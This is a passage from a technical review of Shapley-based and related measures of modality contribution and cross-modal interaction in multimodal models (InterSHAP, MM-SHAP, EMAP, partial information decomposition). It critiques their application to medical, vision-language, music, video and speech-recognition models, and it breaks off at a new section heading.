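Wenderoth, Hemker and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Models*, condense the interactions into one percentage, which they call InterSHAP. It is based on a table with one row and one column per modality. The entry Φᵢⱼ for two different modalities is half of their Shapley interaction index, since each pair appears twice. The entry Φᵢᵢ on the diagonal is the modality's separate effect. InterSHAP is the share of the interactions in the total size of all the entries:

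$$\text{InterSHAP} = \frac{\sum_{i \neq j} |\Phi_{ij}|}{\sum_{i,j} |\Phi_{ij}|}$$

For two modalities this is |I| / (|a| + |b| + |I|). It gives 100% for the model that needs both inputs, 33% for the model that needs either one, 0% for the model that adds their effects, and 25% for the four-run example.

Wenderoth and colleagues tested InterSHAP on generated data, where they knew how the modalities combined. Swift, Ye and O'Reilly (2026), in *Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP*, ran similar tests and report that their results agree with the original ones. When only one modality carried information, the score was below 1%. When the outcome followed the exclusive-or rule (XOR), the score was 99.7%. Under that rule, the outcome is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, so neither input is useful alone. When both modalities carried the same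 information, the score fell within the 30–50% range they expected.

Because InterSHAP uses absolute values, overlap between modalities raises it just as cooperation does. A model with payoffs of 0, 1, 1 and 3 has an interaction of +1 and scores 33%, the same as the model for which either input is enough. Researchers should therefore also report the sign of the interaction.

The result here also depends on whether one averages before or after taking the absolute value. According to *MSCR* (Chen, Wen and colleagues, 2026), InterSHAP averages each entry over the dataset first, so an interaction of +0.20 for half of the examples and −0.20 for the other half averages to zero. Swift and colleagues take the absolute value for each patient first, which would give 0.20.

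Some developers now use InterSHAP to judge training methods. Chen and colleagues train models to beat the average of their single-modality predictions, and count a higher InterSHAP score as evidence of better cooperation between modalities. *Multimodal Information Interactions Bottleneck for Multimodal Self-Supervised Learning* (Wen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the score rose from 5.78% to 7.32% on UR-FUNNY, a humour dataset, and from 1.34% to 2.54% on medical data. But these increases could also come from more overlap between the modalities.

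Chen and colleagues' second measure is the full model's accuracy on examples that every single-modality predictor gets wrong. High accuracy on these examples isn't direct evidence of interaction. Suppose there are three possible answers, and the image predictor gives them probabilities of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05 while the text predictor gives 0.05, 0.45 and 0.50. If the second answer is correct, both predictors are wrong, but averaging their probabilities gives the right answer.

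### Survival with a brain tumour

Swift and colleagues applied InterSHAP to models that predict how long people with glioma, a type of brain tumour, will survive. The data were microscope images of tumour tissue and measurements of gene activity from 575 patients. Researchers often assume that such models do well because they find combinations of tissue and gene patterns that matter only together. Swift and colleagues compared four ways of fusing the two inputs. The table shows the concordance index, the probability that a model correctly predicts which of two patients will live longer, which is 0.5 for guessing.

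| Fusion method | Concordance index | Interaction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early fusion | 0.636 | 4.82% |
| Cross-attention, where each input selects relevant parts of the other | 0.814 | 3.03% |
| Bilinear, which multiplies the two inputs | 0.819 | 3.72% |
| Gated, which learns how much weight to give each input | 0.807 | 4.45% |

The tissue images accounted for 37–44% and gene activity for 52–60%. Interaction accounted for under 4%, even in the bilinear model, which multiplies its inputs. So the better models probably improved mainly by extracting more from each input, and only slightly by combining the two.

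Swift and colleagues also describe better models as having less interaction between modalities, but four models are weak evidence for this. The rank correlation is −0.80, and a third of random orderings would produce a correlation at least that strong in either direction.

The percentages are uncertain because the formula printed in the paper counts only half of the interaction as the interaction term, while also leaving half of it in each modality's value. In the paper's worked example, the payoff is 0 with neither modality, 0.40 and 0.60 with each alone, and 1.05 with both. The interaction is therefore 0.05, so InterSHAP should be 4.8%, but the formula gives 2.4%. The software may well have used the correct formula, since the printed one could not have produced the 99.7% in the XOR test. If it used the printed one, correcting the table would roughly double the interactions to between 6%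 and 10%, which is still small.

The choice of baseline, meaning the values that replace a missing input, had a larger effect. The cross-attention model's interaction score was 3.03% with the dataset's average, 3.51% with another patient's data, and 12.13% with zeros. Swift and colleagues attribute the increase to the unnatural inputs that zeros create, and suggest checking high interaction scores in other studies for the same problem.

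A low score also doesn't prove that tissue and genes act independently in the disease. Separate networks summarised each input before the fusion model received it, and each patient's tissue features were averaged over the whole slide. If a gene pattern matters only when a particular region of the slide looks abnormal, the averaging may have removed the evidence.

Patients with above-average interaction scores survived for a median of 33.6 months, compared with 114.0 months for the rest. The difference shrank but remained after adjustment for age, sex, tumour type and general health. Swift and colleagues rightly warn against treating the score as a new medical indicator. They calculated it from the model's risk predictions, so we should expect some correlation with survival.

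### The scale of the payoff

Swift and colleagues measured the interaction in the logarithm of the risk. Suppose an abnormal slide and an abnormal gene profile each double a patient's risk. If the risk is 1 with neither abnormality, it is 2 with either one alone and 4 with both, so the interaction is 4 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 1. In logarithms, the two effects add, so the interaction is zero.

Measuring an interaction in probabilities can make independent pieces of evidence seem to overlap. If two such pieces each multiply the odds of an answer by four, starting from even odds, the answer's probability is 0.50 with neither, 0.80 with either one alone and 0.94 with both. The interaction is −0.16, because a probability cannot rise above 1 and the first piece leaves little room for the second to raise it. In log-odds the interaction is zero, because the two effects add.

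Shapley values also change with the scale on which the payoff is measured, but the interaction can change sign. A claim that two modalities cooperate or overlap therefore needs to specify the payoff.

### Contributions that average to nearly zero

Lluna combines separately trained models for text, sound and images, and can still make predictions when some inputs are missing. In *Lluna*, Bai, Luo and colleagues (2026) calculated the system's exact Shapley values and interactions on eight tasks. For classification and question answering, the payoff was the natural logarithm of the probability of the right answer, in nats.

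One of the tasks, WorldSense, consists of multiple-choice questions about videos with sound and subtitles. The subtitles were a little misleading by themselves and more useful in combination, but their average Shapley value of −0.007 nats suggests only that they were useless or slightly harmful. That value includes half of their interaction with the sound and half of their interaction with the picture, which were about +0.029 nats each. Subtracting those halves leaves a separate effect of about −0.036 nats.

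The average also leaves out differences between questions. The median value of the subtitles was +0.035 nats, and they were the largest contributor on 53% of the questions. A minority of questions where the subtitles did a lot of harm must have pulled the average below zero.

These effects are too small to support a strong conclusion about subtitles. A change of 0.029 nats multiplies the probability of the right answer by only 1.03, and the interactions were positive on 52% of the questions. The results come from a single trained version of the model, which answered about a third of the questions correctly. Guessing would score between 25% and 33%, because each question has three or four options.

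The interactions were larger when Lluna predicted which patients with mild cognitive impairment would develop dementia. Clinical assessments and PET scans had Shapley values of +0.231 and +0.178 nats, and their interaction was −0.174 nats. The tests may share some information, but the logarithmic scale could produce a negative interaction without any overlap. In the earlier example of two independent pieces of evidence, the logarithms of the four probabilities are −0.69, −0.22, −0.22 and −0.06, which gives an interaction of −0.31 nats.

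Bai and colleagues report the full Shapley interaction index, while each entry in InterSHAP's table is half the index. Doubling the InterSHAP entries makes the two sets of numbers comparable.

### Which word interacts with which part of the image?

An interaction between whole modalities doesn't show which parts of them work together. *MultiSHAP* (Wang and Wang, 2025) therefore calculates a separate interaction for every pair of an image patch and a text token. For a 10-token question about a 49-patch image, this gives a table of 490 numbers. A number is positive if the patch and token together raise the score more than the sum of their separate effects, and negative if they raise it less. The column for one word can be displayed as a heat map over the image.

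Each number is estimated by sampling coalitions, with the missing words masked and the missing patches set to zero. With 128 coalitions, one example took 70 seconds on a laptop.

Wang and Wang's description of their sampling leaves it unclear which interaction index they computed. They write that they spread their samples over the coalition sizes, which would fit the Shapley interaction index, since it gives every size the same total weight. But their published algorithm draws coalitions uniformly at random from all possible subsets, and with 59 players nearly all of those contain between 20 and 40 players. Sampling this way estimates the Banzhaf interaction index instead, which gives every coalition the same weight. The Banzhaf index is a legitimate choice, and *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025)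 uses a version of it deliberately, but it can give different results from the Shapley index.

Wang and Wang summarise a table with a synergy ratio, which is the sum of the positive entries divided by the sum of all the absolute values. In one example, a model correctly diagnosed Cornelia de Lange syndrome from a photograph of a face. The positive entries added up to 45.59 and the negative ones to −38.92, for a ratio of 0.54. The heat map highlighted the area between the eyebrows, the eyes and the groove above the upper lip, where the syndrome has typical signs.

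The ratio does not show whether the answer is right. One model wrongly called a bottle top orange with a ratio of 0.62, higher than in the correct diagnosis. The same model correctly answered "No" to "Are both dogs white?" with a ratio of 0.41. Wang and Wang interpret the first case as harmful synergy with colourful objects elsewhere in the picture, and the second as helpful suppression of the white dog. Both interpretations are plausible, but any result would fit at least one of the four categories (helpful or harmful synergy, helpful or harmful suppression).

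All ten ratios in the table of examples lie between 0.41 and 0.62. Sampling error may partly explain this, because random errors are as likely to be positive as negative, which pulls the ratio towards 0.5. Repeating the calculation with a new sample of coalitions would show which cells of a heat map are stable.

### Do the interactions make the model more accurate?

A model may have strong interactions that never change its final answer. Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, test for this by removing the interactions from a model's predictions and measuring how much accuracy it loses. Their method is called EMAP, for empirical multimodally-additive projection. For a dataset of N pairs of texts and images, it works as follows:

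1. Run the model on every text with every image, which takes N² runs, and record its scores for each possible answer.
2. For each text, average the scores over all the images. For each image, average them over all the texts.
3. For each original pair, add the text's average to the image's average and subtract the average of all N² scores.
4. Choose the answer with the highest resulting score and compare the accuracy with that of the original model.

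In symbols, the new score for text tᵢ and image vᵢ is

$$\hat f(t_i, v_i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j} f(t_i, v_j) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j} f(t_j, v_i) - \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{j,k} f(t_j, v_k)$$

Hessel and Lee prove that EMAP's scores are the closest to the model's own, in squared error, of all scores that are the sum of a text part and an image part. *MultiViz* (2022) gives a formula showing that the part EMAP removes has the same form as the interaction I. For a given example, it is the interaction computed by replacing the missing input with inputs from the rest of the dataset.

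On synthetic data that required an interaction between modalities, EMAP reduced one model's accuracy from 99.6% to 49.4%, where guessing scores 50%. It reduced LXMERT's accuracy from 70.3% to 40.5% on a version of VQA balanced to require the image, and from 60.3% to 41.0% on GQA, another set of questions about images. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 23.4% on VQA and 18.1% on GQA, so LXMERT also learned a good deal from the separate inputs.

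Hessel and Lee then tested seven tasks based on social media posts, such as judging the sentiment of a tweet with a picture. EMAP made almost no difference to the scores on six of them. On the seventh, which was about how far a tweet's text and image overlap, it lowered the score by 2.4 points.

On one of the sentiment tasks, a linear model, which can only add the effects of text and image, scored 76.1%. A more flexible model, which could also learn interactions, scored 80.9%, and it still scored 80.7% after EMAP removed them. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from better use of each input separately. Without this test, the improvement could easily have been credited to interactions.

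EMAP does not reveal whether a task needs both modalities. Suppose the right answer is "yes" only when both the text and the image show a certain sign, and all four combinations are equally common. A model that outputs 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no" needs both inputs, as in the first row of the opening table. Its EMAP score is 0.75 when both signs are present, 0.25 when one is and −0.25 when neither is. A threshold of 0.5 still classifies every case correctly, so the test would show no loss of accuracy.

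Hessel and Lee checked all 16 rules that give a yes-or-no answer from one binary text feature and one binary image feature. An additive score can reproduce 14 of them. The exceptions are XOR, which gives "yes" only when the two features differ, and its opposite. They also randomly generated more than 5 million rules with three features per modality, and an additive model could not fit any of them. EMAP is good evidence about whether a particular model's interactions improve its accuracy on a particular dataset, but Hessel and Lee warn against using it to draw conclusions about the task.

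### Synergy in the data

Partial information decomposition starts from the data instead of from a model. It asks how much two modalities X₁ and X₂ reveal about the correct answer Y. The total is their mutual information with Y, the average reduction in uncertainty about the answer when both are known, and the decomposition has four parts:

$$I(X_1, X_2; Y) = R + U_1 + U_2 + S$$

R is redundant information, which either modality can provide. U₁ and U₂ are the information unique to each modality, and S is synergistic information, available only from both together. In an example from *Foundations of Multisensory Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a person smiles while telling an obvious joke, and the smile and the words are redundant. Sarcasm can be synergistic, because we may recognise it only when the words and the tone disagree.

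Synergy in the data and interaction in a model can differ completely. If the data follow the XOR rule, all of the information is synergistic, but a model that ignores the image has no interaction. The reverse can happen when a scan and a report each show 1 for a lesion and 0 otherwise, and always agree. Their information is entirely redundant, yet a model that multiplies the two numbers would be correct for every patient and have an interaction. With zeros as the baseline, the payoff for a patient with a lesion would be 0 with neither input, 0 with either one alone and 1 with both, which gives an interaction of +1. A researcher who took this for synergy in the data would conclude that doctors need both the scan and the report, when either would be enough.

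Researchers can also apply the decomposition to a model by using its predictions as Y. *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions* (2023) does this for several kinds of model, and the results still differ from interaction as this section defines it. An additive model for detecting sarcasm had a synergy of 0.33 between sound and text. An additive model can have synergy because the decomposition measures information about the predicted label, and adding two scores and applying a threshold can produce a label that neither input determines alone, as in the earlier rule that needs two signs.

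The decomposition is also limited, because the data don't determine its four parts. In Wen and colleagues' equations, the information from one modality alone is the redundancy plus that modality's unique part, R + U₁ or R + U₂. Together with the total information, this gives three measurable quantities for four unknowns. They fix the difference between redundancy and synergy, R − S, but we can raise both by the same amount, lower each unique part by that amount, and still satisfy every equation.

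In extreme cases, the equations are enough to determine redundancy, unique information and synergy. Under the XOR rule with random inputs, neither modality provides any information alone, so R, U₁ and U₂ must all be zero and the synergy is 1 bit. But for the rule that needs two independent signs, each modality alone provides 0.31 bits and the two together provide 0.81, so redundancy can be anywhere from 0 to 0.31 bits and synergy anywhere from 0.19 to 0.50.

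To choose a value, a researcher needs a further definition of what it means for two modalities to provide the same information, and several are in use. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are independent coin tosses and Y is the pair of results. Most people would say that each toss provides 1 bit of unique information. But Williams and Beer's original 2010 definition gives 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy, because it compares how much each toss reveals about Y, not whether they reveal the same thing. Later definitions give zero for both, though they disagree with one another in other cases. Estimates of synergy are therefore comparable only if they use the same definition.

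## What have these scores found in multimodal models, and do other measures agree?

Parcalabescu and Frank first used MM-SHAP on six image-and-text models from 2019 to 2021: LXMERT, CLIP and four versions of ALBEF. In their final training, two of the ALBEF versions learned to find the image that fits a caption, one to locate the object that a phrase describes, and one to answer questions.

One of the tests, the VALSE benchmark, pairs each picture with a correct caption and a "foil", the same caption with one phrase changed to make it wrong. The change may affect, for example, the number of objects, their positions or who is doing what. The payoff was the model's score for how well a caption fits the picture. The table shows the average text share for correct captions and how often each model scored the correct caption above its foil.

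| Model | Text share | Correct caption scored higher |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LXMERT | 41.9% | 59.6% |
| CLIP | 50.7% | 64.0% |
| ALBEF, locating objects | 56.0% | 66.0% |
| ALBEF, image search (Flickr30k) | 60.6% | 72.1% |
| ALBEF, image search (MSCOCO) | 60.9% | 73.6% |
| ALBEF, question answering | 62.4% | 50.7% |

Earlier work had found that all the models it tested leaned towards the same modality. Parcalabescu and Frank conclude that the direction depends on the model and that further training can shift it, as the ALBEF versions show. The text share also typically differed by about 12 percentage points between individual examples, which the averages don't show.

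The shares had almost no relation to accuracy. For most models and types of foil, the correlation between an example's text share and whether the model classified it correctly was around 0.02, and it rarely reached 0.12. On counting questions, LXMERT ranked the correct caption above the foil 69.2% of the time when the correct numbers were small, but only 42.6% of the time when they were large and the foils used small ones. Its text share was nearly the same in both cases, at 47.3% and 46.4%.

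Parcalabescu and Frank take the lack of correlation between MM-SHAP and accuracy as evidence that MM-SHAP measures something else. But a score made up mostly of sampling error would also be uncorrelated with accuracy. The consistent differences between models suggest that the shares aren't just noise, though CLIP's 50.7% is the least informative because sampling error would also pull a share towards 50%.

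### Matching and mismatched captions

LXMERT, which looks like a visual model in the table, relies more on text for some inputs. On photographs from the MSCOCO dataset, its text share was 35.5% with their own captions and 62.8% with captions from other pictures. The text share of the ALBEF version trained on MSCOCO fell from 63.4% to 54.3%, and CLIP's hardly changed.

On VALSE, LXMERT's text share was nearly the same for captions (41.9%) and foils (43.7%). This is probably because LXMERT recognised only 47.6% of the foils, compared with 99.1% of the mismatched MSCOCO pairs, so its output changed much less on VALSE. The published tables give only the shares, so we can't tell whether the 62.8% for obvious mismatches comes from a strong effect of the text or from dividing one tiny number by another.

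The text share also depends on the task. LXMERT's was 51.5% when it answered questions from VQA and 45.7% when it judged whether the same kind of question and answer fitted the picture. For the ALBEF version trained on questions, the shares were 66.7% and 58.2%. Parcalabescu and Frank suggest that training on VQA increases the influence of the text because the wording of a question often indicates the likely answer.

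### Models that write their answers

In 2024, Parcalabescu and Frank measured four models that generate text, each with 7 billion parameters. They used 100 examples from each dataset and took the probability of each token the model wrote as the payoff. The table shows the results for VQA.

| Model | Released | Accuracy | Text share: answer | Text share: explanation after the answer | Text share: reasoning before the answer |
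| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BakLLaVA | October 2023 | 72% | 87% | 63% | 61% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | January 2024 | 39% | 97% | 69% | 71% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | January 2024 | 61% | 89% | 84% | 83% |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | August 2024 | 86% | 85% | 83% | 83% |

Text outweighed the image in every case. The image counted for more when the models explained an answer than when they gave it, but the difference ranged from 28 points for LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral to 2 for mPLUG-Owl3. Parcalabescu and Frank also report that the shift is larger when a model reasons before it answers than when it explains afterwards. This holds when the models choose between captions. On MSCOCO, BakLLaVA's text share was 88% for answers, 72% for later explanations and 65% for prior reasoning. On VQA, the two kinds of explanation differ by at most 2 points, and the shift is not always larger for prior reasoning.

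Some of the shift could also come from averaging, because the explanations are longer than the answers. Averaging signed values over many output tokens lets opposite effects cancel, which can't happen in a one-letter answer.

On VALSE, these models had text shares of 87% to 96% for their answers, compared with 42% to 62% for the older models. The shares aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that newer models use images less. The older models' text was only the caption, while the newer models' text was the whole prompt, which ends by introducing the answer and opening a bracket for its letter. Hiding those words could greatly change the probability of the letter "A", regardless of the picture.

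The MSCOCO results are the best evidence that a high text share doesn't necessarily mean unimodal collapse. The four models had to pick which of two captions, shown in random order, fit a picture. In Parcalabescu and Frank's earlier experiments, the wrong MSCOCO caption came from another picture. If it did here too, the captions alone don't reveal the answer, and a model that ignored the image would be right about half the time. The models were right 99% to 100% of the time with image shares of only 4% to 13%, so the image must have determined almost every answer.

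### Music

Morais and Fuentes (2025), in *Investigating Modality Contribution in Audio LLMs for Music*, applied the method to two models that answer questions about recordings, using questions from the multiple-choice benchmark MuChoMusic. They divided each recording into as many segments as there were text tokens and calculated the payoff from the logits of the tokens in the model's own answer.

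A balanced share between modalities does not indicate that a model performs well. Qwen-Audio answered 47% of the questions correctly with an audio share of 21%. MU-LLaMA had an audio share of 47% but answered only 32% correctly, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. With a worked example added to the prompt, the audio shares were 23% for Qwen-Audio and 50% for MU-LLaMA.

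In an earlier experiment that Morais and Fuentes cite, replacing the music with noise or silence barely changed accuracy on this benchmark. This fits Qwen-Audio's low audio share. It is also compatible with MU-LLaMA's high audio share, because a model that is close to guessing can change many of its answers without becoming less accurate.

But MU-LLaMA's share may also be inflated. Morais and Fuentes used 10 joining orders and found that its positive and negative audio values were about equally strong and spread over the whole recording, even when the question was about a single sound. Sampling error would look like this, and with equal numbers of segments and tokens, it would produce a share near 50%. Qwen-Audio's values are more convincing. When it answered that a piece contained a bell, the segments with the bell had positive values for the word "bell", and Morais and Fuentes found the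 same pattern for other single sounds.

The share also depends on the task. Morais and Fuentes report that Qwen-Audio's average audio share increased to "0.73%" when it described recordings instead of choosing an answer. They presumably mean 73%, since the share for multiple-choice questions was already above 20%.

### Video

Pollard and Wray measured six models on four sets of multiple-choice questions about videos. Besides the whole video's share, they calculated its per-feature contribution, which compares a typical frame with a typical word. The results for the 50 questions from EgoSchema show how much these two measures can differ. The last column gives the accuracy after they masked every frame.

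| Model | Frames | Video's share | Video's per-feature contribution | Accuracy | Accuracy without video |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrozenBiLM | 10 | 9% | 31% | 20% | 20% |
| InternVideo | 10 | 20% | 51% | 36% | 22% |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 16 | 11% | 30% | 56% | 38% |
| LLaVA-Video | 64 | 15% | 16% | 72% | 46% |
| LongVA | 128 | 12% | 7% | 48% | 38% |
| VideoLLaMA3 | 180 | 30% | 14% | 70% | 44% |

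With three modalities (video, question and answer options), Pollard and Wray regard a share of one third as balanced and conclude that models underuse video. One third is a doubtful reference point when the modalities differ so much in length. The average EgoSchema question has 24 words and its options have 109, so InternVideo's 10 frames are only about 7% of the players, and a 20% share for video is high by comparison.

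They also made the questions harder by adding wrong options taken from other questions. As the number of options grew, the per-feature contribution of the video and the question rose and that of the options fell. Some of this is arithmetic, because irrelevant options add words with small values, which lowers the average for option words. The ablation results were mixed. With 10 extra options, masking the video lowered VideoLLaMA3's benchmark score by 40 points instead of 26 on EgoSchema, but by 15 points instead of 20 on LVBench, a set of questions about hour-long videos.

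In another comparison, Pollard and Wray asked Gemini to rank the frames by their importance for each question. Its rankings barely correlated with those from the Shapley values. Pollard and Wray conclude that the models often rely on irrelevant frames. However, 5,000 coalitions give only a rough estimate of the value of each of 180 frames, and a ranking based on rough estimates would correlate weakly even with a perfect ranking.

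### Speech and lip movements

*Dr. SHAP-AV* covers six models that transcribe speech from sound and video of the speaker's lips. The researchers added the noise of many people talking, at signal-to-noise ratios down to −10 dB, where the noise has ten times the power of the speech. They used two datasets, LRS3 (TED talks) and LRS2 (BBC programmes).

For most models on LRS3, sound accounted for 63% to 73% of the total with clean speech and 38% to 46% at −10 dB. Auto-AVSR was the exception, staying at about 57% throughout. The table gives the audio shares for the four models also tested on LRS2.

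| Model | Clean speech | 0 dB | −10 dB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-AVSR | 65.4% | 62.2% | 46.0% |
| Omni-AVSR | 59.9% | 57.3% | 42.7% |
| Auto-AVSR | 56.5% | 56.3% | 55.3% |
| Whisper-Flamingo | 94.7% | 93.1% | 88.3% |

The paper concludes that the balance depends on each model's architecture rather than on the dataset. Whisper-Flamingo is a clear counterexample, because at −10 dB its audio share was 40% on LRS3 and 88.3% on LRS2. The researchers attribute this difference to its video encoder having been trained on LRS3 but not on LRS2, which makes the training data at least as important as the architecture in this case.

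Noise level affected the shares much more than difficulty did. At −10 dB, Omni-AVSR's audio share was 45–46% whether it transcribed a clip well or badly, while Whisper-Flamingo's varied between 38% and 45% with no consistent trend. Background music and environmental sounds shifted the balance towards video less than other voices did. At −10 dB, the models also got far fewer words wrong with music or environmental sounds (2.6% to 7.8%) than with other voices (26% to 41%).

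*Dr. SHAP-AV* calls the audio shares at −10 dB a persistent bias towards sound, on the grounds that a model should then depend almost entirely on the lips. But the sound may still be useful at that level, as the low error rates with music suggest. The share also adds up absolute values, so a burst of noise that makes the right word less likely counts as much as a syllable that makes it more likely. An audio share of 40% could therefore come from a model that extracts useful information from the sound or from one that the noise misleads. Reporting positive and negative values separately would help distinguish the two.

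The balance can also change within a sentence. In clean speech, the audio share rose from 65% near the beginning to 71% near the end for Whisper-Flamingo, and from 63% to 72% for Omni-AVSR. It varied by less than 3 points for AV-HuBERT. These figures come from only the 20 longest clips.

### Newer and larger models

The newest general-purpose model in these five studies is VideoLLaMA3, from early 2025. None of the studies measured a proprietary model, and the general-purpose models have about 7 billion parameters or fewer. The modality shares they report are therefore poor evidence about later or much larger models.

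Parcalabescu and Frank think their method would also work on proprietary models accessed over the internet, but the calculation is slow. On one graphics card, comparing the contributions for an answer and its explanation took about 7 minutes per example, and about 25 minutes with the LLaVA-NeXT models. Withholding the images, as Asadi and colleagues did with several proprietary models, takes much less computation. But the MSCOCO results show that we can't infer a model's text share from how well it does without the image, or the reverse.

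### Three measures of LXMERT

Researchers have applied several measures to LXMERT on visual question answering, which allows a direct comparison. One is the perceptual score, the input-swapping measure that Gat, Schwartz and Schwing introduced in 2021. The figures in the table come from Parcalabescu and Frank. The last row is the full accuracy of 72.5% minus the accuracy after deleting the image (31%) or the question (8%).

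| Measure | Image | Text | Text as a share of both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MM-SHAP | 48.5% | 51.5% | 51.5% |
| Perceptual score | 32.5 points | 41.6 points | 56% |
| Accuracy lost by deletion | 41.5 points | 64.5 points | 61% |

All three put text ahead, by very different margins. The Shapley formula itself is not the reason. For two modalities, the gap between their Shapley values in a whole-modality game is always the same as the gap between their ablation losses:

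$$\phi_{\text{text}} - \phi_{\text{image}} = v(\text{text}) - v(\text{image})$$

Here that is 31 − 8 = 23 points, which is also 64.5 − 41.5. So with the same payoff and baseline, ablation and whole-modality Shapley values always agree on which of two modalities matters more, and by how much. MM-SHAP finds a near balance because it uses the model's output instead of accuracy, treats tokens as players and adds up absolute values.

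The perceptual score and deletion both use accuracy, so the baseline probably explains most of the difference between them. If the full accuracy was about 72.5% in both experiments, LXMERT would have scored about 40% with a random image and 31% with a random question, well above its scores with those inputs deleted. A random question often has the same type of answer as the original. If both are yes/no questions, for example, the model may answer correctly by chance, whereas an empty question doesn't indicate what type of answer is needed. The perceptual score measures the effect of a misleading input and deletion measures the effect of an absent one, so the difference between their results isn't evidence against either.

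Parcalabescu and Frank say that they disagree with Gat and colleagues, who found that LXMERT relies more on text. They cite LXMERT's text share of 41.9% on VALSE, where the task is to match captions with pictures. But Gat and colleagues' perceptual score comes from question answering, where Parcalabescu and Frank's own method also gives text a slight lead, so the apparent contradiction is mostly due to the difference between tasks.

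They side instead with Frank, Bugliarello and Elliott (2021), whose *Vision-and-Language or Vision-for-Language?* reports that vision matters more. They describe that study as a cross-modal ablation, which hid part of one modality and tested how well the model could fill the gap when information from the other was also missing. The models became worse at filling in words without the relevant parts of the image, but could still fill in parts of the image without the text. This measures how much one modality helps to reconstruct the other. A model could use images heavily to predict missing words and still answer most questions from their wording, so the result doesn't show which modality matters more in question answering.

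### Equal shares, unequal losses

Some disagreements do cast doubt on a score. On EgoSchema, the video and the question each had a 15% share in LLaVA-Video's predictions. Masking the video lowered the model's accuracy by 26 points (13 of the 50 questions), while masking the question raised it by 4 points (2 questions), which could easily be chance. Pollard and Wray suggest that the models match the video to the options and hardly need the question.

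That explains the accuracy but not the question's 15% share, which may come from the choice of payoff. The payoff is the logit of the correct option, but a model's choice depends on how that logit compares with the others. If a word in the question raises the logits of all five options by the same amount, it receives a positive Shapley value without affecting the answer. Pollard and Wray also calculated the shares for the logits of the wrong options. LLaVA-Video's were nearly the same as for the correct option, at 17% for the video, 17% for the question and 66% for the options. We would expect this if much of the measured effect were common to all options, but it doesn't prove that. Using the correct option's logit minus the highest of the others as the payoff would remove the common part.

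The whole video's share agrees with ablation somewhat better than the per-feature contribution does. Across the six models in the EgoSchema table, the video's share has a rank correlation of 0.67 with the accuracy each model loses when the video is removed, while the per-feature contribution has one of −0.29. Six models are too few to be confident, and FrozenBiLM had no accuracy to lose because it was already at chance. The negative correlation is unsurprising, since a model given many frames can depend heavily on the video but very little on any one frame.

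The measures disagree more sharply in speech recognition. In clean speech, video accounts for 27% to 37% of the Shapley total for most of the models on LRS3 and about 43% for Auto-AVSR. Yet when *Dr. SHAP-AV* removed the video, error rates stayed close to those with both inputs. Removing the sound raised error rates by a factor of 10 to 100 for most models. The error rates of AV-HuBERT and Omni-AVSR rose less, probably because their training had included lip-reading without sound.

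Redundancy between sound and video doesn't explain the credit given to video in the four models without lip-reading training, including Auto-AVSR. Shapley values do credit an input that could have replaced another, but these models' transcripts were almost useless with video alone and nearly as good with sound alone as with both inputs. If the payoff followed transcription accuracy, video would add almost nothing whether it joined before or after the sound, and its Shapley value in a whole-modality game would be close to zero.

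The token-level game differs because most of its coalitions contain some of the sound. Lip movements that are useless alone and unnecessary with a complete recording may be valuable when half of the sound is missing. A video share of 43% might then correctly measure the video's contribution when recordings are damaged, which the ablation does not test. Removing the video can also lower the payoff, a log-probability, without changing any word in the transcript.

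Sampling error could also be pulling the video's share up towards 50%. Auto-AVSR's shares stay suspiciously close to that value at every noise level. Two sampling methods gave similar results, but both add up absolute values of estimates, so both could have the same bias. Testing the model with both modalities, each one alone, and neither, using the same log-probability payoff, would show how much the video contributes to a complete recording. Repeating the token-level calculation with several times as many samples would show whether the rest of the video's share comes from sampling error.

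## Do the scores identify the right modality when the answer is known?

When two scores disagree about an ordinary model, it is hard to tell which is right because we don't know which inputs matter to the model. If we did, we would not need to estimate it, as Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Human judgement can't settle the disagreement, because a model may reach the same diagnosis as a doctor from something the doctor would never look at. Researchers therefore build models that have to rely on a particular input, and check whether a score attributes the prediction to that input.

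### Forcing a model to use one input

Adding a clue that always agrees with the correct answer does not establish which input the model relies on, because the model may not need the clue. In one dataset of dogs and birds, the background matched the label perfectly, and the dataset's creators treated it as the only correct explanation. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) found that a model trained on those pictures was also highly accurate with the animals alone.

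They solve this by making the other clues useless. They keep each image's label with probability r and flip it otherwise. With r = 0.5, the new label can't be predicted from the original image. They then add an artefact, such as a watermark or a blur, to every image whose new label is positive. A model with accuracy well above 50% must be using the artefact.

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 classifiers this way on pairs of similar bird species, and 70% of them were more than 95% accurate. In those models, the region with the artefact should have received nearly all the credit. SHAP did best of the five methods they tested, but gave that region only 69% of the total absolute value. The region covered 40% of the image on average, so random scores would have given it 40%, and SHAP's result is about halfway between that and full credit.

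The methods also detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. Zhou and colleagues point out that removing inputs can easily hide a watermark but can't easily create one. Similarly, if a model predicts that a patient is healthy because the text report doesn't mention a lesion, masking words in the report may not reveal the reason.

When r is above 0.5, the original picture is partly informative, and the known answer becomes a range. Take accuracy as the payoff and treat the artefact and the rest of the image as two players. Guessing gives 0.5, the artefact alone gives the full accuracy p, and the rest of the image alone gives at most r. The artefact's share of the Shapley values is then

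$$\text{share} \ge \frac{2p - r - 0.5}{2p - 1}$$

For a perfect classifier, this lower bound is 1.5 − r, so if 80% of the labels are unchanged, the artefact must receive at least 70%. SHAP's scores fell as r increased when the artefact was a watermark, but did not follow this pattern for the other artefacts. We should expect some mismatch, because SHAP explains the model's output and the bound applies to accuracy.

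### An image-dependent and a text-dependent classifier

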